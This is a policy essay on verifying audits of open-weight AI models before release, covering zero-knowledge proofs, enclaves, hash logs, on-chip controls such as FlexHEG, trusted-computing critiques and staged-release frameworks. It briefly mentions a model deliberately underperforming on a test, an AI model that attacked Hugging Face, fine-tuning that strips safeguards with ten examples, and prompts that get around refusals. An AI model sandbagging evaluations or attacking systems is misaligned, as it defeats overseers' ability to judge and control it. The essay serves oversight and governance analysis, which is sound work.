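FlashProve handles Maverick, by far the largest model in the table, although Maverick uses only about 17 billion of its parameters for any one token. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that FlashProve needs one H100 and about 39 minutes of preparation for each model. Checking a proof takes about 17 seconds, but producing one takes 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as running the model normally. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) describes a method that reduces this work by proving only a sample of the model's layers. It reports a test on a Llama 2 model with 70 billion parameters,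 but only in a single run.

Solberg points out that, by default, a FlashProve proof checks just one token, the model's most likely choice after a given text. That is enough for a multiple-choice test, where the answer is a single letter. At FlashProve's speed, one H100 could prove the answers to 10,000 such questions in about 26 hours. FlashProve is much less suited to testing whether a model can break into a network, which involves writing long replies and using outside tools.

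Sable proves every token of a reply, for 6.4 cents per 4,096-token request. But it is not zero-knowledge, and Solberg calculates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal a closed model's weights. Solberg recommends the system for open-weight models and auditors. A single audit of 10,000 questions would stay below that number of proofs, but repeated audits would not. Solberg, who compares Sable with FlashProve, is a competitor of FlashProve but credits it with smaller proofs and with protecting the weights.

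In an unusual step, FlashProve's team also used Lean, a program that verifies proofs, to show that the method accepts only true statements and keeps the weights hidden. Pogorelec reports Anthropic's caveat that the paper, the Lean version and the code people run may not match exactly. An auditor would still want experts to examine the code.

These systems could also let users check whether they are getting the audited model. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes a provider committing to a model and then proving that each response came from it. Participants at *AViD Workshop 2026* thought proving which version is running was already technically feasible. Developers might also want this because it would help them detect an insider who had tampered with a model.

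Zero-knowledge proofs have a serious limitation for audits, though, because they hide the model but not the test. The developer has to run the model to produce the proof, so it needs the questions. In the survey's design, the questions are public. Bucknall and colleagues found that both zero-knowledge audit proposals they reviewed let the developer see the whole audit.

The developer can partly solve this by publishing its commitment before the auditor reveals the questions. It then can't train that model on them without breaking the commitment. However, the auditor would need new questions for the next model and could not use this approach for questions that are too dangerous to show the developer. An enclave handles both cases better, provided its hardware stays secure.

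### Who checks the test?

An attestation or a proof can establish that a particular model got a particular score on a particular test, but not that the test was a good one. The cryptography would work just as well if the questions were too easy, the scoring counted dangerous answers as harmless, or the model deliberately performed badly. In the Gemini trial, people at AVERI judged the answers, and an attestation can't show that their judgements were correct.

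Keeping a test secret makes its flaws harder to find. Bucknall and colleagues find the case for public scrutiny of evaluations compelling, but think there are ways to build trust without revealing the questions. An accreditation body could examine evaluators and approve those that meet a standard. Bucknall and colleagues see an early form of this in the EU's AI Act, which lets the Commission appoint independent experts. Evaluators could also keep national security tests secret while being more open about the rest.

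Keeping the test secret from the developer prevents it from helping to improve the test. Bucknall and colleagues quote Anthropic on an early audit by METR, then called ARC. After reading the final report, Anthropic said that if it had known more about the auditors' approach, its knowledge of the model could have helped them find worrying behaviour. Bucknall and colleagues would rather give evaluators more information about the model, even if the evaluators waste some time rediscovering what the developer already knows. That protects the auditor's independence, but it depends on the developer handing over the right information.

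In the procedure that Schnabl and colleagues designed, a regulator sees the test code and questions before the audit, so at least one other organisation can look for mistakes, though the regulator would need enough expertise to recognise a weak test. Evaluators could also publish their questions after retiring them, so that everyone else could check the work. But by then a developer might already have released the weights based on the result, and the most dangerous questions would still have to stay secret.

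## Which objections confidential audits answer

The tools for confidential audits are designed mainly for closed models. An evaluator who wants to test a published model in secret can download the weights and run the test on her own machines, which Trask and colleagues call "trivial".

This is harder with the largest models. An evaluator testing Kimi K3 would probably have to rent the hardware, and the company renting it out might be able to read her questions. She could prevent that by renting a secure enclave. She would still need nothing from Moonshot, the developer, so there would be no contract to negotiate and no code to review.

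For open-weight developers, confidential audits are useful mainly between the end of training and publication. Secrecy matters during this period because a developer may decide never to publish a model that does badly in an audit, and a leak during the audit would release that model anyway.

### What an auditor could examine in an enclave

In the Gemini trial, the evaluators only sent questions and read the answers. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) describes a deeper kind of audit tried by Pour Demain, a Brussels AI policy think tank. The auditor can record and alter the model's internal activity during a test, while the enclave limits what she can take out. Pour Demain ran the inspection software on GLM-5.1, a Z.AI model with about 744 billion parameters, using eight GPUs. The enclave made the work take 33 to 38 per cent longer.

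McCann-Sayles and Verma work for Tinfoil, which supplied the enclave, so they have a commercial interest in the result. The trial is good evidence that the method works on a very large model, but Z.AI's model wasn't secret, so the trial doesn't show that a developer would trust the method with private weights. A worst-case test also needs hostile training, which isn't among the functions that McCann-Sayles and Verma list.

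After a model's release, the main reason to use an enclave is to audit training data that the developer wants to keep private. The developer could load the data into the enclave and let an auditor search it without being able to copy it. But the auditor would also need evidence that the developer had trained the published model on that data and nothing else. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews 20 proposed hardware controls and places cryptographic proof of training among the least mature.

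### One model, from audit to download

Suppose a developer has finished a model and wants an audit before publishing it. The hashes here are invented and shortened.

1. The developer uploads the encrypted weights to an enclave, which calculates their hash, 3f9a.
2. The auditor runs her test. The enclave signs an attestation that ties the result to 3f9a and to the hashes of the test code and questions, and the attestation goes into a public log.
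3. The developer publishes the weights.
4. A hospital downloads the file and calculates its hash. If the hospital also gets 3f9a, it has the model that the auditor tested.

Schnabl and colleagues designed this comparison for a company that serves its model from an enclave, but it works equally well for a downloaded model. The hospital needs no special hardware, because any computer can calculate a hash. If the developer released a different version after the audit, everyone who checked would notice.

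The hospital then fine-tunes the model on its own records, which produces a file with the hash c27e. The log has no entry for c27e, so the certificate no longer applies. This is the right outcome, since nobody has tested the new model, but the hash can't show how much has changed. Changing one of the model's billions of numbers would produce a completely different hash, and so would removing every safeguard. Compressing the model to fit on a laptop also voids the certificate. Gomes notes that popular tools now let people run such compressed versions at home, so many honest users would have files that no auditor had tested.

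A model can also become more dangerous while its weights, and therefore their hash, stay the same. Somebody may build better hacking tools for the model to use, or find a prompt that gets around its refusals. The certificate would still match the file, but the auditor's conclusion would be out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's findings can become misleading within days or weeks. They want auditors to state the assumptions behind each conclusion and to withdraw it automatically when those assumptions fail. For published weights, though, the withdrawal would only be a warning to users.

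### Records of descent

An enclave can also record which model another one came from. Schnabl and colleagues use this to link a compressed model to its original, and say the same step could handle fine-tuning. If the hospital had trained its model this way, anyone could confirm that c27e came from 3f9a. The enclave could also record hashes of the training program and the data.

Such records would help establish who was responsible for a fault, because a chain of them would show who changed the model and in what order. A regulator could also require new tests whenever a record showed a large amount of extra training.

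But the record would not show that the hospital's model was safe. Fine-tuning on harmless data can accidentally weaken safeguards, and the enclave would sign the same kind of statement whether or not this had happened. The amount of training is also a poor indicator of safety. Gomes cites an experiment in which researchers compromised a model's safeguards with as few as ten training examples, for less than $0.20. European guidelines make someone who modifies a model responsible as its provider only if the change is significant, and Gomes points out that the changes that matter most for safety can be too small to qualify.

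People who want to remove safeguards also have no reason to make a record. They can train the model on an ordinary machine and post the result. Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by 2025, according to research cited by Gomes. Most people who share harmless models would have no reason to make a record either, so a missing record would do little to help anyone find the dangerous ones.

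Records of descent may be more useful in a worst-case test, where the auditor examines a version of the model that the developer has deliberately made dangerous. That version has a different hash from the one the developer will publish. A signed record linking the two would show that the developer hadn't substituted a weaker model to get a better result.

### If audits were free, instant and leak-proof

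Some objections are about the practical burden of an audit, while others would apply to any audit. To separate them, suppose that every developer could have its model audited for free, with an immediate result and no risk of a leak, but that the questions and scoring were no better than today's.

| Objection | With such an audit | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Audits cost small developers too much | Answered | The audit is free |
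| Audits delay releases | Answered | The result is immediate, though a law could still impose a waiting period |
| An audit could expose weights or trade secrets | Answered | The auditor can't copy them |
| Public inspection makes an audit unnecessary | Answered | Repeating the public's work costs nothing, and the result comes before release |
| Users can alter the model afterwards | Eased | Auditors could test many more hostile versions, but not ones that use methods invented later |
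| A release may add little to existing risk | Eased | Auditors could give every rival model the same test, but someone must still decide how much added risk is acceptable |
| Rules protect large companies | Eased | Small rivals pay nothing, but large companies can still lobby over thresholds |
| Officials can reward friends and punish enemies | Eased | Officials can't secretly change a signed result, but they can choose the test or ignore the result |
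| Foreign models remain available | Eased | Foreign developers could take part without exposing their weights, but nobody could force them to |
| Tests can't prove that a model is safe | Untouched | The test is no better than before |
| Blocking publication restricts speech | Untouched | The legal problem comes from the block, however good the audit |
| Restricting access weakens defenders | Untouched | The models that help defenders most are also likely to do worst on a test of hacking ability |
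| Restrictions push people towards unofficial copies | Untouched | People would still want a model that failed |
| Restrictions hurt countries that can't train their own models | Untouched | A foreign government could still decide what they may use |
| Audits rely on a few chip and cloud companies | Untouched | Someone still has to make and guard the hardware |

The objections in the last group mostly concern what a government does with a bad result. A law that required an audit but left the developer free to publish would avoid most of them. But such a law would not let the government stop a dangerous release, which is the reason some supporters want audits, and better technology can't settle that disagreement.

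Confidential audits are still expensive with existing tools. Most of the cost is specialists' time, which an enclave doesn't reduce and may even increase, since the evaluator and the developer have to review each other's code. A small developer would still need an exemption or a subsidy.

Delay looks easier to fix, because much of the legal work and code review that slowed the Gemini trial needs to be done only once. After agreeing on a contract and a program, a developer and an auditor could test each new version in the time it takes to run the test, which would be a substantial improvement on a 30-day review. A worst-case test would still take as long as the hostile training.

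Today's tools largely answer only one objection in the table, that audits would expose secrets, and developers of closed models have the most reason to raise it. Open-weight advocates press hardest on altered copies, political favouritism and defenders' access, and even a perfect audit would at most ease those objections.

The case for audits would be stronger if free audits also covered derivatives. A hosting site could test every uploaded model, and a business could refuse any file without a certificate. That would catch many openly shared altered models, although it wouldn't reach private copies. The tests wouldn't need enclaves, since the site would already have the weights.

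Signed results could also limit political abuse if a law made restrictions depend on them. For example, if the Commerce Department had been allowed to restrict Fable only after publishing the model's score on a fixed test, outsiders could have compared that score with those of models the department had not restricted. But preventing officials from falsifying results does not limit abuse when they can act without any test result, as they did in June 2026.

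### Who holds the machine?

Even a leak-proof audit would depend on the companies that make the chips and run the data centres. *TEE Anchor* (2026) considers an attacker with physical access to a machine. Known attacks let such a person read an enclave's memory and, on some Intel enclaves, extract the signing key and forge attestations. *TEE Anchor* proposes that a trusted organisation vouch for the machines it manages. The auditor then has to trust that organisation as well as the chip's manufacturer.

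The Gemini trial used one of the Intel technologies that *TEE Anchor* lists as vulnerable to forgery, though nothing suggests that Google attacked it. Using another company's machines would protect the auditor better.

Few companies can offer suitable machines. Gomes notes that Nvidia dominates the design of frontier AI chips and the Taiwanese company TSMC dominates their manufacture. Google rents out enclaves but also competes with the developers that might use them. A Chinese developer might reject an audit that depended on American chips, and an American regulator might reject one that depended on Chinese chips.

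This dependence is less serious for open weights than for closed ones. Once the developer publishes the model, other people can test it on any hardware, which may expose a forged result. They can't repeat the secret questions, but they can ask similar ones and see whether the scores are plausible. People outside the company can do this with a closed model only if the developer allows it.

### Putting the check in every chip

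The July 2026 letter doesn't mention audits. Gomes, who also opposes restricting open weights, discusses enclaves, attestation and zero-knowledge proofs. Gomes argues that governments can't control copies of a file but can control physical chips, so checks should go into the hardware that trains and runs models.

Gomes relies most on a design called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a design in which each AI chip would share a sealed enclosure with a second processor that could see everything going in and out. If someone tried to open the enclosure, it would erase the secret keys inside and could permanently disable the chip.

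The second processor could verify claims, such as a developer's claim to have trained a model with less than a certain amount of computing power. It could also enforce rules by blocking jobs that break them. The chip's owner or a group of governments might set those rules. To keep the rules current, the processor could block the chip unless it received an update about every three months.

A system like this could stop chips from running a copy of a powerful model whose approved safeguards have been removed, which no audit of the original model can do. The hospital's model could still run if an authority had approved it or if the rules allowed small changes.

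However, the three rules Gomes suggests starting with would not achieve this. The first would make chips log training runs above a threshold of computing power, but an attack that needs ten examples would fall far below any such threshold. The third would require chips to check in regularly with an authority or lose some of their abilities, which by itself wouldn't stop anyone from running an altered model.

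Gomes's second rule is hard to reconcile with open weights. It would tie models at roughly the current frontier to approved machines, so nobody could copy them without permission. A model that people can't freely copy is not open-weight in the ordinary sense. The rule would also restrict how people deploy frontier models, although Gomes says that the rules don't do this.

Petrie and colleagues address this conflict more directly. They acknowledge that people could fine-tune unencrypted weights on ordinary chips, and suggest caution about which models may leave the protected system. More powerful models would stay encrypted and run only on approved devices. A foreign government could then have private access that nobody could withdraw, but it couldn't change the model or see its weights. This would be safer than relying on a service like Fable, but it wouldn't help a researcher who wanted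 to study the model's internals.

### How soon could chips do this?

Ansari considers on-chip metering, which counts the calculations a chip performs, plausible but notes that it has no working prototype. Ansari cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years and widespread adoption another four years. A programme that started at the end of 2026 would therefore reach widespread use between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Nvidia's H100 chips already count their own operations, but Ansari considers those counters the weakest option against a dishonest owner because engineers designed them to help find faults, not to resist tampering.

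Older chips would keep working without the controls. Gomes accepts this and compares it to the phase-out of leaded petrol, when governments tolerated a transition of several years. The comparison is helpful for new chips, but AI models also become easier to run over time, so people may soon be able to get a given ability without the controlled chips. Petrie and colleagues accept that FlexHEG could probably govern only the frontier.

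Putting the controls in everyone's machines would also give many more people the physical access an attacker needs to break an enclave. Ansari argues that the realistic aim is to make tampering detectable rather than impossible, as nuclear inspectors do. This could work in a data centre that inspectors visit, but it would be much harder with chips in people's own machines.

Even secure controls couldn't detect every misuse. Petrie and colleagues say that a chip can't detect whether someone is looking for a software flaw to fix it or to exploit it. Hugging Face had this problem with commercial providers' safeguards in July 2026, and a rule in its own hardware might have stopped its investigation altogether.

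### The free-software objection

Free-software campaigners objected to a similar idea more than twenty years ago, when Microsoft, Intel and others were promoting "trusted computing", a set of hardware features for personal computers. One feature, remote attestation, lets a computer prove to another computer over a network what software it is running. Richard Stallman, in *Can You Trust Your Computer?*, called the plan "treacherous computing". He feared that companies would refuse to deal with any computer whose owner had changed its software, and that the owner would have no way to hide the change.

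This has since happened on some phones. Stallman's later additions to the essay describe how Google's attestation service checks whether a phone is running an official version of Android. Some banking apps won't run on GrapheneOS, a modified version. Owners are free to install GrapheneOS but may lose access to their bank's app.

Stallman, in *What Does It Mean for Your Computer to Be Loyal?*, rejects remote attestation entirely but accepts software that checks signatures, as long as the user fully controls the check. A hospital controls the check if it compares a downloaded model's hash with a public log and can run the file even if the two don't match. But if the hospital's chips can run only files that a government has approved, the government controls the check.

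Read literally, Stallman's rule would also exclude the attestation in a confidential audit. But when an AI company rents a server for one test and proves to an auditor what that server is running, nobody loses control of a personal computer, so the harm Stallman describes hardly arises. The objection is therefore weak against audits before release and much stronger against controls on every chip.

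*'Trusted Computing' Frequently Asked Questions* (Anderson, 2003) describes a close precedent for derivative models. IBM and HP were apparently preparing a version of Linux for trusted computing, which they would have to submit to a laboratory for evaluation. Linux's licence lets anyone change the code and share the result, but a changed version would have no certificate, so it wouldn't work with other trusted software. Anderson expected the cost of evaluation to keep volunteers out.

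Under FlexHEG-style approval, people might also have the legal right to fine-tune a model but be unable to run the result on any controlled chip. Free audits would remove the expense that worried Anderson, but users would still need permission to run their fine-tuned models.

Anderson also warned that whoever controlled the infrastructure would gain enormous power, and imagined an American president with a button that turned off every PC in China. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that requiring a chip to have a current licence for general use would amount to a remote off-switch. Such a switch could expose open models to the kind of order that cut off Fable in June 2026, which would remove one of the main reasons to use them.

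### Replies to the free-software case

Some supporters of trusted computing replied that attestation was voluntary because owners could refuse to provide it. Petrie and colleagues make a related point about FlexHEG, arguing that if the chips only verified claims and didn't enforce rules, governments would gain no new coercive power.

Schoen (2003), in *Trusted Computing*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, had already answered the argument about choice by pointing out that owners will face great pressure to provide an attestation if enough websites and programs demand one. The banking apps are evidence of this. A chip that only verified claims would be less intrusive than one that enforced rules, but a cloud company or regulator could still refuse to deal with people who declined to provide an attestation.

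Other defenders said that critics were blaming the hardware for what companies might do with it. *tcpa rebuttal*, by an IBM employee, pointed out that the security chip was separate from Microsoft's larger project and already worked with Linux. The author also opposed using such technology to control the copying of music and films.

The history of trusted computing gives each side some support, because the danger came later than critics had feared but did come. Anderson thought that by 2008 users might find the consequences of turning trusted computing off intolerable. In 2015, Stallman conceded that the security chips in PCs had failed as a way to enforce copying restrictions and weren't dangerous. By 2022, newer chips supported remote attestation, the function critics had objected to, and Stallman had reversed his judgement.

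*Tied to the Mast: A Response to RMS's Principles for Loyal Computers*, a 2014 response to Stallman, called the passages on remote attestation the weakest part of his definition of a loyal computer. It asked whether he meant to stop users from ordering their own computers to become disloyal. An open-weight developer might want to do something similar, giving up some control over a machine for a few hours so that an auditor would believe the result. Such a commitment seems easy to defend if the developer chooses it and it soon ends, but harder if the law requires it or it lasts for the life of the chip.

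Petrie and colleagues suggest limiting what the authorities could do with FlexHEG. Governments would need one another's approval to change the rules, and a "bill of rights" would permanently guarantee owners certain basic uses, such as running small groups of chips. But because these guarantees would be permanent, nobody could reliably correct a mistake in them later. Gomes adds public logs of every enforcement action, rules that expire unless governments renew them, and seats for civil society groups in the oversight body. These protections are sensible, but they depend on rival governments agreeing to create and respect them.

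Schoen proposed a compromise called Owner Override. An owner who was physically at the computer could make it issue an attestation that didn't match the software it was running. A virus couldn't do this, so attestation would still reveal intruders, but nobody could use attestation to enforce rules against the owner. Owner Override would also defeat FlexHEG's enforcement, since an owner could claim to be running an approved model while running a stripped one.

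Owner Override would ruin confidential audits too if it applied to the machines that run them, because a developer could attest that it had tested one model when it had tested another. Schoen accepted that the override would rule out uses in which someone needs to trust a computer but not its owner. Schoen was writing about personal computers, however. Owners could keep full control of the machines they use themselves, while developers ran audits on separate machines that had no override. Auditors could then rely on tests made before release, but regulators would have to give up using attestation to control what people do with a model after they download it.

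## Proposals for releasing weights only after testing

Several proposals would let a developer publish a model's weights once tests give enough reassurance. Four that show the range come from Thinking Machines, from a Brussels think tank, from Z.AI working with Concordia AI, and from Anthropic. None would ban open weights as such. They disagree mainly about what should happen when a model fails and who should decide that it has failed.

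### Widening access in steps

Thinking Machines would open a model gradually. The company might first let a small group send prompts to a version it hosts, then give the public monitored access, and finally release the weights. Along the way, vetted defenders could fine-tune the model on the company's servers, and vetted safety researchers could examine its internal activity. At each stage, the company would choose the most open option that the evidence supports.

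Staged release gives defenders time to patch their systems while the developer can still cut off an abuser, and it shows the developer how people try to misuse the model. The company doesn't promise that every model will reach the last stage. It also expects some models to become safer to publish as defences improve, so a decision to hold one back need not be permanent.

Thinking Machines has not yet decided what evidence would justify moving to the next stage, how to treat uncertain results, what should pause a release, or how to measure whether defenders are ready. It plans to publish a fuller framework that includes conditions for stopping. Its own example, Inkling, was a fairly easy case because stronger open models already existed. The company still considered whether Inkling's ability to handle images and sound, or the ease of customising it, might make familiar dangers easier to exploit.

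### Tiers that public institutes define

In *Beyond the Binary* (July 2025; published as a research paper in February 2026), Özcan and colleagues propose that government AI safety institutes develop the risk thresholds and testing methods, with help from specialists in fields such as chemical weapons. One model for this is the British institute's work on safety cases, in which a developer makes precise claims about a system's safety and supports them with evidence and argument.

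Most models could stay open under this scheme. If a frontier model crossed a threshold but offered clear scientific benefits, only credentialed researchers could download it, much as scientists apply for access to the UK Biobank's health data. Others could experiment with it in a sandbox without getting the weights. The sandbox looks safer, since letting researchers download the weights depends on every recipient keeping them private.

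A model too dangerous for any tier would stay unpublished. Özcan and colleagues want to preserve openness, but they accept that AI may advance so far that most of the world never gets access to some models. Open-weight advocates probably like this part of the scheme least.

The scheme also needs institutes that agree. Özcan and colleagues acknowledge that Britain's institute concentrates on frontier safety and Singapore's on particular applications, and they were unsure of the American institute's direction. In their later article, they expect rules to develop from voluntary industry efforts into binding law, but they don't say when.

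### Green, yellow and red models

The framework that Tse and colleagues published in November 2026 covers open weights in the most detail. Five of its eight contributors work for Concordia AI. The other three work for Z.AI, a company that publishes near-frontier weights and that, under this guidance, should sometimes stop doing so.

A model belongs in the green zone if the risk is broadly acceptable for the original and any versions other people might make, including maliciously fine-tuned ones. The developer can then publish the weights. In the yellow zone, the developer should restrict or stage the release, for instance by hosting the model while evaluating whether to publish the weights. In the red zone, the developer suspends the release and evaluates the model again. If someone discovers only after publication that a model belongs in the red zone, the response has to come from hosting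 sites, defenders and governments.

Tse and colleagues want developers to consider together where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what a skilled attacker could make it do, and how well society could withstand the harm. The last factor is sensible but hard to apply to open weights, because people everywhere can download the same file, and an ability that is acceptable in a well-prepared society might not be in a badly prepared one. A developer that judged by the least prepared country might never publish a strong model.

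The framework is guidance, so a developer would normally decide which zone its own model belongs in. Tse and colleagues give the example of the staged release of GLM-5.3, in which Z.AI set the length of the delay and judged the results itself.

### Anthropic's agency

Anthropic (2026) published its *Advanced AI Framework* in June, a month before Dario Amodei's statement on open weights. The framework would apply to developers that train models using more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

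Such a developer would have to test its models for loss of control (an AI system acting outside its developer's control), help with biological weapons or offensive hacking, and automated research that could make the other dangers worse. It would also have to hire an independent evaluator, who would see the developer's most capable models and unredacted risk reports and publish a separate assessment. Developers might choose lenient evaluators, so Anthropic suggests that the government rate evaluators and assign highly rated ones at random.

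Anthropic then offers legislators several options for acting on the results. Under one, a government agency could intervene if a developer had skipped a required report, if the evaluator was unqualified or lacked enough time or access, or if either assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe. The agency could fine the developer or stop it from deploying further models until it fixed the problem. In extreme cases, the agency could make the developer restrict a model already in use.

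The June framework has no separate rules for open weights, and several of its provisions fit them badly. A developer must report on a new model when deploying it, so the agency might first learn of a problem after the weights were public, when an order to restrict access would achieve little. A fine or a bar on the company's next model would still penalize the company, but it would only deter future careless releases.

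Amodei's July statement suits open weights better because he calls for tests before release, but he does not say what should happen to a model that fails.

| | Thinking Machines | Özcan and colleagues | Tse and colleagues | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the threshold | The developer | Government safety institutes | The developer, using published red lines | Legislators, with a yearly review by an agency |
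| Who tests | The developer and outside testers it chooses | Developers and safety institutes | The developer, plus outside auditors for the most capable models | The developer and an independent evaluator |
| What permits release | Little added risk, and defenders who are ready | Proof that the model meets a safety standard | Acceptable risk even after malicious fine-tuning | No finding of significant catastrophic risk |
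| How long it takes | No fixed period | No fixed period | No fixed period | Risk reports every six months, but no fixed period before release |
| After a failure | The model stays at a more restricted stage | Vetted researchers only, or no release | Restricted release (yellow) or suspension (red) | Fines, a bar on further models, or restricted access |
| Legal force | None | Voluntary at first, binding later | None | A statute |

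None of the four proposals sets a deadline for giving a developer an answer. This matters more for open models than for closed ones. Mozilla estimates that open models are about four months behind closed ones, so a four-month review could double the lag. Open-weight advocates who fear indefinite delay can point to the missing deadline in every proposal, including those from companies that publish weights.

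### Which models need a test?

Anthropic's June framework would miss some models that Amodei's July statement seems to cover. Suppose a start-up earns $50 million a year, spends $300 million on research and trains a model that could help someone build a biological weapon. The model would reasonably count as "sufficiently capable", but the company would be too small for the June rules to apply. Anthropic concedes that dangerous models may become cheaper to train, and that a threshold based on capabilities may then make more sense than one based on training costs.

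Amodei has also welcomed industry proposals to test the most capable models and entirely exempt weaker ones, such as those from start-ups and universities. At least one open-weight company, the American start-up Reflection AI, has asked for something similar. At a meeting in June, it argued that open models should get exemptions from the government's framework based on their capabilities, according to a news report quoted in *6 months to live for open models* (Lambert, 2026). Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models and helped build the Olmo family, was not endorsing a test, and Reflection AI had not yet released a model that could be tested. Still, the two sides come closest to agreement on a threshold that exempts weaker models.

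A high threshold for testing could still cover many of the models people use. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* cites Hugging Face figures showing that about 200 models, or 0.01 per cent of those on the site, account for nearly half of all downloads. Popular models are not always dangerous, but the figures suggest that regulators would not have to examine all two million models on the site.

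The proposals also differ over whether open models should face a stricter limit. Amodei wants the same requirement for open and closed models, while Tse and colleagues would treat an open model as dangerous at a lower level of ability. A regulator could reconcile these positions by setting one limit on harm and testing every model in the most dangerous form outsiders could obtain. The test would therefore remove an open model's filters but leave a closed model's in place.

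Proposals differ more on which dangers to test for. Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their analysis of how openness adds to risk, because they see no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it worse, although the red lines they borrow from an earlier framework include it. Thinking Machines had Inkling tested for scheming and sabotage, and Anthropic would make tests for loss of control compulsory. The stricter approach seems wiser, because OpenAI could deactivate the model that attacked Hugging Face, but nobody could deactivate every copy of an open-weight model.

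### A model that passes until someone tampers with it

Suppose an American company wants to publish Model A. As built, it refuses to help with cyberattacks and passes every test. But after testers fine-tune it as a determined attacker would, it can break into well-defended networks. Another company's Model B has similar abilities and has been available for anyone to download for two months.

A company with a strong open model is likely to find that someone else has already published a comparable one. In a ranking of general ability that Mozilla reproduced in September 2026, the top four models were closed and the next four were open.

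Thinking Machines would probably publish Model A, perhaps after a period of hosted access. It released Inkling partly because people could already download models at least as strong and defenders were already dealing with them. But it calls a finding that comparable models are available important but not sufficient, so it might hesitate if Model A ran on a laptop while Model B needed a rack of servers.

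Özcan and colleagues would withhold Model A's weights from the public, though credentialed researchers might still get a copy. They want a fixed safety standard, and a rival's release of Model B doesn't make Model A meet it. Model A's developer would lose out because another company was careless, which is one reason Özcan and colleagues want common standards that Model B would also have failed.

Under the framework by Tse and colleagues, whether Model A can be released depends on how badly it failed. It can't be green, because a green rating must also hold for maliciously altered versions. If the altered model crosses a red line, the developer suspends the release, regardless of what else is available. If it falls short of a red line, the model is yellow, and the developer can weigh the small added risk against the benefits. Two careful companies could choose different zones based on the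 same test results, and the one that chose yellow could then sell its model.

Anthropic's June framework is ambiguous about whether an assessment would cover modified versions of an open-weight model. The agency could act if an assessment found that a model "as deployed" posed a significant risk of catastrophe, even with its active safeguards taken into account. A developer could argue that Model A passes because it has active safeguards. An evaluator could reply that publishing the weights also deploys every version that people can easily make from them. The evaluator has the better argument, because a safeguard that an attacker can delete isn't active against that attacker, but lawmakers would need to write this interpretation into the statute.

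Anthropic's definition of catastrophic risk depends on whether a model would "materially contribute" to serious harm, so the developer could also argue that Model A contributes little when attackers already have Model B. Anthropic also wants the agency to hold equally capable models to the same standards. But if Model B came from a small or foreign company not covered by the law, the agency could block Model A and do nothing about Model B.

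If Model B had not come out, Thinking Machines would have much more reason to hold Model A back. If Model B then appeared two months later, the company would have much less reason, even though Model A had not changed. A standard that works this way rewards companies for waiting until someone less careful releases first. The strict standard has the opposite fault, since it keeps a model from legitimate users without taking the dangerous ability away from attackers.

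A developer that points to Model B should have to prove that the two models are similar by tampering with both equally hard. OpenAI did not do this with gpt-oss's rivals. General benchmarks are a poor substitute for this testing. Özcan and colleagues note that Anthropic flagged its closed Opus 4 model as a potentially high risk for weapons, while DeepSeek published an update to its R1 model that scored higher on general benchmarks. They acknowledge that those scores don't measure the risks that worried Anthropic, so the comparison can't show whether R1 was as dangerous.

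### What open-weight advocates accept

Lambert opposes a flat ban but agrees that the United States needs a policy for open models as capable as Claude Mythos. In July 2026, Lambert expected the government to ban or indefinitely delay any open model much more capable than GPT-5.5 or GLM-5.2, probably within six months. That has not happened so far.

Lambert's objection to a government review doesn't depend on that forecast. Lambert argues that reviews of open models would move more slowly than reviews of closed ones, partly because closed models are easier to secure and their makers lobby more effectively. Meanwhile, attackers could immediately download an equivalent foreign model. Lambert thinks the only ceiling that could work is a global agreement on managing the risks of AI models.

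Krikorian (2026), Mozilla's chief technology officer, argues in *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?* that a company's power to revoke access comes from its contract with its customers, and that the attackers people fear were never customers. This is a good reply to the claim that being able to revoke access to a closed model protects the world from open ones. It doesn't apply to testing a model before publication, when the developer still holds the only copy.

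Krikorian also points out that one developer can use an open model to run a scam-call operation while another uses the same model for a nurses' advice line. The products differ because of the software around the model, which suggests regulating the products. That works well for businesses that regulators can find, but it does much less about an attacker who writes the software in private. Krikorian doesn't name any condition on release that Mozilla would accept.

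The Open Source Initiative has also focused on opposing restrictions. Its executive director, Duane O'Brien, argues in *Why Openness Matters More Than Ever* (2026) that trade block-lists and executive orders would not make open models disappear, and would leave Americans less able to study and secure the models that everyone else keeps using. The organisation's *We Must Open the Frontier* (2026) supports calls for more investment in American open models and attaches no testing conditions.

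The Initiative does press developers to share code and data information as well as weights. This would make a test before release easier to check, so the demand is compatible with requiring one.

A permanent tier for approved users conflicts with the Initiative's principles because its definition of open-source software forbids discrimination against people or fields of use, as *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) explains. For the same reason, Lambert does not count licences with extra conditions as open source, such as GLM-5.3's, which requires a security review above a $10 billion threshold. The Initiative could presumably accept a staged release that ended in full publication, but not the label "open source" for a model that only vetted researchers could have.

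Hugging Face's position is less clear. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* lists it among the companies that signed the July letter, which doesn't address whether a failed test should stop a release. Hugging Face's comments after the July breach concerned safety measures on hosted models and don't show what it would accept for published weights.

The letter's signatories asked for continued access to open models "already available worldwide, with proportionate safeguards", as Just Security quotes it. Just Security reads "proportionate safeguards" as leaving room for mandatory tests. That reading may be too hopeful, since the passage concerns models people can already download, and a safeguard could be much milder than a test.

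Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI and one of the signatories, has gone further. He told reporters in Washington that he was open to mandatory testing before deployment, although the "right version matters a lot", according to a reporter's notes in thezvi's *AI #179 Part 2*. OpenAI sells mostly closed models and already tests them, so a mandate would be less of a burden for it than for a company such as Reflection AI. But Altman's remark shows that someone can support open weights and also accept a mandate.

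### Who may stop a release?

Agreement breaks down over whether an outsider can block a release after a bad test result. Under the proposals from Thinking Machines and from Tse and colleagues, the developer itself must withhold the weights. A company that ignores a published red line may be embarrassed, but nobody can enforce the limit, and a company whose model fails has the strongest reason to find the result unclear.

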